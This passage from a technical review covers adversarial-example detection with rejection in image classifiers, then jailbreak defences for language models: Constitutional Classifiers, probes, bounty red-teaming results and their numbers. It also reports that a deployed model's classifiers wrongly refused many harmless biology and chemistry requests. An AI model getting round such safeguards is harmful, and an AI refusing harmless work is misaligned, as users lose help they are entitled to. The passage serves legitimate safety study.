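In a later attempt to add several rejection classes, the network put all the adversarial examples into a few of the new classes and left the others unused. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* adds a loss term that spreads the examples across the rejection classes, and reports higher proven accuracy as a result.

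Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to get a guarantee without retraining the classifier. They assume a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most Ld. The margin q is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If an attacker moves x to x̂ and the label changes, then

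q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖x̂ − x‖₂

To succeed, an attack has to make one score lose the lead and another take it. The margins before and after the attack add up to at most the combined change in those two scores, which is at most √2 times the change in the whole list of scores. A successful adversarial example within ε therefore has a margin below √2 · L · ε, and the detector rejects every input with a margin below that threshold.

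With a known L, this guarantees that the detector rejects every altered image within ε whose label differs from that of the correctly classified original. Zhang and colleagues tested it on SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network with L = 1 by design. At an L2 budget of 0.5, less than a third of the L2 change that 8/255 allows, the detector rejected 58.5% of clean images, and at 1.0 it rejected 95%. (The paper's discussion gives 35% to 41% at 0.5, but those figures belong to versions that estimate L.)

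SortNet's own certified radius is the distance within which its label provably can't change. A rule based on this radius rejected 86% of clean images at 0.5. The paper's formula gives the radius as q/(√2 · L), which makes the two rules identical, so the apparent advantage probably comes from a looser calculation of the radius.

With rejection, the detector's proven robust accuracy is also no higher than the network's own without rejection. A clean image with a margin above √2 · L · ε has no adversarial example within ε, so the detector accepts only clean images on which the network was already provably robust. The detector's benefit is that attacks on the remaining images lead to rejections instead of wrong labels.

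Half the threshold would be enough for a good score on robust accuracy with rejection, the same factor of two as between detection and classification. The detector couldn't accept both x and x̂, because two margins above half of √2 · L · ε would add up to more than the limit of √2 · L · ε. On SortNet, with a budget of 1.0, the detector would then have to reject 58.5% of clean images instead of 95%.

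For most trained networks, nobody knows a useful value of L. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it for each input z, using a ten-step attack of their own that moves z to a point z′ within ε:

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

They measure both margins for the label of z, so q(z′) is negative if the label changes. The detector rejects z when q(z) + q(z′) is at most √2 · L′ · ε. By the definition of L′, the right-hand side equals q(z) − q(z′), so the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an input when a ten-step attack changes its label. This is close to CPR's rule, with a search radius equal to the whole budget.

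It should catch nearly every attack, because the original image, which has a different label, is always within reach of the search. For the same reason, it rejects every clean image on which a ten-step attack succeeds. The table shows the percentage of clean images rejected.

| L2 budget | SortNet, L known | VGG16, ordinary training | VGG16, adversarial training | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
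| 0.1 | 10.5 | 29.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 31.5 | 74.8 | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| 0.5 | 58.5 | 92.7 | 29.8 | 34.4 |

The first three networks classify CIFAR-10 images. The detector caught all the tested attacks on the ordinary VGG16 and between 95% and 98% of those on the adversarially trained one, but only the results in the SortNet column are guaranteed for every attack. The ImageNet figures look good partly because ImageNet images contain many more values, so the same L2 distance is a fainter change. A second version of the detector rejected 90.5% of clean images on the ordinary VGG16 under an L∞ budget of only 2/255. Adversarial training reduced the rejections far more than any change to the detector did, which supports adding rejection to a robust classifier instead of using it as a substitute for one.

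Zhang and colleagues describe 62% to 82% of the successful CIFAR-10 attacks as formally certified, meaning that L′ was large enough for the proof to cover them. Checking this requires the clean original, which a defender doesn't have, so the result doesn't guarantee detection of new inputs. Under an adaptive attack that maximised the margin of the wrong class, the certified share fell from 76% to 9% at a budget of 0.1, although the detector still caught every example. Using a more cautious estimate of L raised the share to 98%, but the detector then rejected two percentage points more clean images. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of the adaptive attempts succeeded, but the attacker didn't try to mislead the ten-step search.

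### A verifier beside an unchanged classifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier also leaves the classifier alone, but it puts adversarial training into a second network. For a clean image of class y and a chosen wrong class r, their training attack looks for an altered image u within 8/255 that minimises

CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

Here f is the classifier, g is the verifier and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct class. G measures how far u is from the signature of class r. The signature is a set of up to 256 hidden values that best separate real members of r from adversarial examples aimed at r. The third term therefore makes u resemble a real member of r in the classifier's hidden values.

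The verifier then minimises a sum of three losses: the error on the clean image, 1.5 times the error on u, and half of a term that keeps its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's. In use, the system discards the signatures and compares the verifier's confidence in the classifier's answer with a separate threshold for each class.

For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 targeted attacks that fooled the classifier, 100 for each target class, and optimised them against the verifier as well. Two of the three L∞ attacks were not used in training, but all three got past the CIFAR-10 verifier about 57% of the time. When they set the threshold to reject only 1% of clean images, instead of about 5%, the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10 fell to about 22%. An L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, which nearly always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, got past the verifier only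 38% of the time on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier only with other detectors, but their results can be roughly compared with those of a robust classifier. Their classifier correctly labeled about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images. An attacker could make it mislabel nearly all of these, and the verifier missed 57% of the attacks, which leaves a robust accuracy with rejection of about 40% at 8/255. Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, also a ResNet-18, correctly labeled 48.6% of images under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit without rejecting any.

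The attacks differ, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far's aimed at one chosen class per image, so an attacker who could try all nine would probably lower the 40% further. But the system keeps more of its accuracy on clean images. Even after rejecting about 5.5% of them, it classifies at least 87% correctly, compared with 82.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

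## Refusing suspicious requests in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer anyway. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, therefore runs separate classifiers on the conversation and blocks it if they flag it as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is less useful.

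### Training data from written rules

The training data come from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describes harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the rules on chemical weapons, for example, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, with harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues then create more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary requests collected from contractors.

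Like adversarial training, this teaches a classifier to label disguised inputs correctly, and it may work less well on disguises missing from the data. But Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

Adding examples based on the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless requests more reliably can use a stricter threshold without refusing more of them.

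### Where the classifiers sit

In the 2025 system, an input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the reply while the model writes it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply once this estimate exceeds a threshold. It can't take back words that the user has already seen, so in the last part of training the prediction after t tokens is the highest estimate so far:

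p(t) = max σ(z(τ)), over all τ up to t

Here z(τ) is the classifier's score after token τ, and σ converts it into a number between 0 and 1. In a test with 10,000 jailbreaks, the system stopped 117 replies only after harmful information had appeared.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals below fixed limits. Minimising E_A + E_D, by contrast, treats attacks as if they were as common as clean inputs.

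### Benefit and cost in 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports a test with 10,000 machine-made jailbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. Some of the prompts were designed to get past classifiers, but all were written in advance, so the test did not measure performance against an attacker who keeps adjusting.

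In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic says this increase is not statistically significant. But an extra screen can only add refusals, so the uncertainty is about the size of the increase.

They also required 23.7% more computation, nearly all of it to read requests. The average conversation in Anthropic's estimate had 19,323 tokens of input, including earlier turns and documents, and 607 tokens of output.

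### Testing by people

For a stronger test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if another language model judged that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an average answer from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417).

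None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an improved version would have refused 1.74%. The improved version also blocked more of a sample of the participants' prompts than the prototype did, but the participants had written those prompts against the prototype.

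The best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions. Sharma and colleagues used this to estimate how much a partial defence helps with a long process. They assumed that a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a partial answer 50%. With the classifiers, the average chance per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of success would be about 36,000 times lower than with an unguarded model (the paper gives five orders of magnitude). This calculation assumes independent steps and no retries, so it is only an illustration. But it shows why blocking some of a language model's answers can be useful, whereas an attacker may need an image classifier to accept only one image.

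### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request. The combined classifier worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a screen that uses less compute in front of it.

In the final design, the screen is a linear probe. It takes the values that the language model computes anyway while writing, and adds them up with learned weights to get a score for harmfulness. Averaging the score over recent tokens prevents a single odd word from triggering it. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier reads the conversation, and the system decides on the combined score:

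0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of conversations and the system marked 0.05% of all conversations for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the forwarded conversations would have ended in a refusal.

The probe's errors and the classifier's errors were also more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more jailbreaks. The ensemble of specialists likewise relied on members that make different errors, but here the classifier uses text and the probe uses the model's internal values.

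The table compares four systems. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost of the screening (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures | Failures per million test requests | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
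| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% in 2025. It also says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the fall from that is about a third. Both intermediate systems also had lower refusal rates than the final one.

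The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 requests, which is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks in the table. At the 2025 design's failure rate, that many requests would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the result could be luck, even though testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. The three newer systems together had eight failures in about 993,000 requests, less than half the older rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, but the comparison is still rough because Cunningham and colleagues changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds.

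All these figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both tested several versions before release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the US centre agreed that the safeguards on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, were extremely strong. Neither account includes the institutes' own measurements. Skilled testers have still obtained harmful answers from every version in the table. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the UK institute found a way past every system it tested.

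### Requests with no correct answer

Robust accuracy with rejection counts every rejection of an altered input as a success. This is lenient for pictures, because an altered picture of a cat still has a correct answer, "cat", which the system doesn't give when it rejects the picture. The same scoring is correct for disguised harmful requests, because a system should refuse to help make a nerve agent however the user words the request.

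This doesn't make the screening any easier. The classifier must label each conversation harmful or harmless, and conversations labeled harmful are blocked. It is therefore closer to a robust two-class classifier than to a detector that can decline to choose a class. A fooling matrix would also be useless, because with two labels each input has only one possible wrong label.

The 2026 system has something like Chow's reject option when the probe passes a conversation to the second classifier. This takes only a little computation, so it can happen often.

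Some requests also have no obvious label. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The answer to a vaccine researcher's question may be useful to the researcher but dangerous in other hands. Refusing to answer is a second-best output, as is refusing to classify the altered cat.

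### No agreed distance between requests

Tramèr's proof requires a distance between inputs that obeys the triangle inequality, and there is no agreed distance of this kind for requests. Adding the single word "gas" to a question about making mustard turns a harmless request into a harmful one. Translating the question into French changes nearly every word but not what the user wants.

Sharma and colleagues still needed to know whether a disguised prompt in their automatic tests was equivalent to the original. They gave both to a model without safeguards and discarded the disguised one if the answers had too little in common. This is a practical test of equivalence, but it gives no perturbation budget that one could halve. It also need not satisfy anything like the triangle inequality, since one answer can overlap enough with each of two others that have little in common with each other.

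The proof therefore doesn't carry over directly. Neither does Tramèr's quick check for implausibly good claims, because there is no table of robust classifiers at half the budget to compare with a claim of 95%. Developers instead report hours of testing, numbers of attempts and prize money, which measure how hard particular people tried. A perturbation budget, by contrast, defines a set of changes that a proof can cover completely.

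### Who receives the false refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Since attacks are rare, many of those refusals may go to people with harmless questions, and some users are refused more often than others. In 2025, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points overall, but by 3.4 points on 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry. They wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of the questions in an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

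Chow's rule explains why a developer might accept this. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the expected loss is lowest when the system blocks every request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. For this reason, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

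Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints about refusals of harmless prompts and quoted Anthropic's estimate that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from telling requests apart better and how much from blocking less. A retrained cybersecurity classifier, by contrast, flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

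Anthropic has also tried to reduce the harm of false refusals. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model normally answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This is milder than the outright rejection in most image experiments, but a false alarm can still inconvenience users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a file or a web search result can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious, and that users pay for some requests blocked before any reply. The safeguards against some kinds of AI development work were at first invisible to users. Anthropic apologised and made them visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms (Fortune, 2026).

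Security professionals whose work regularly triggers the classifiers can now apply to an Anthropic verification programme that gives them classifiers which block less. The same question can then get an answer for one user and a refusal for another, a distinction that a classifier can't make from the text of the request alone.
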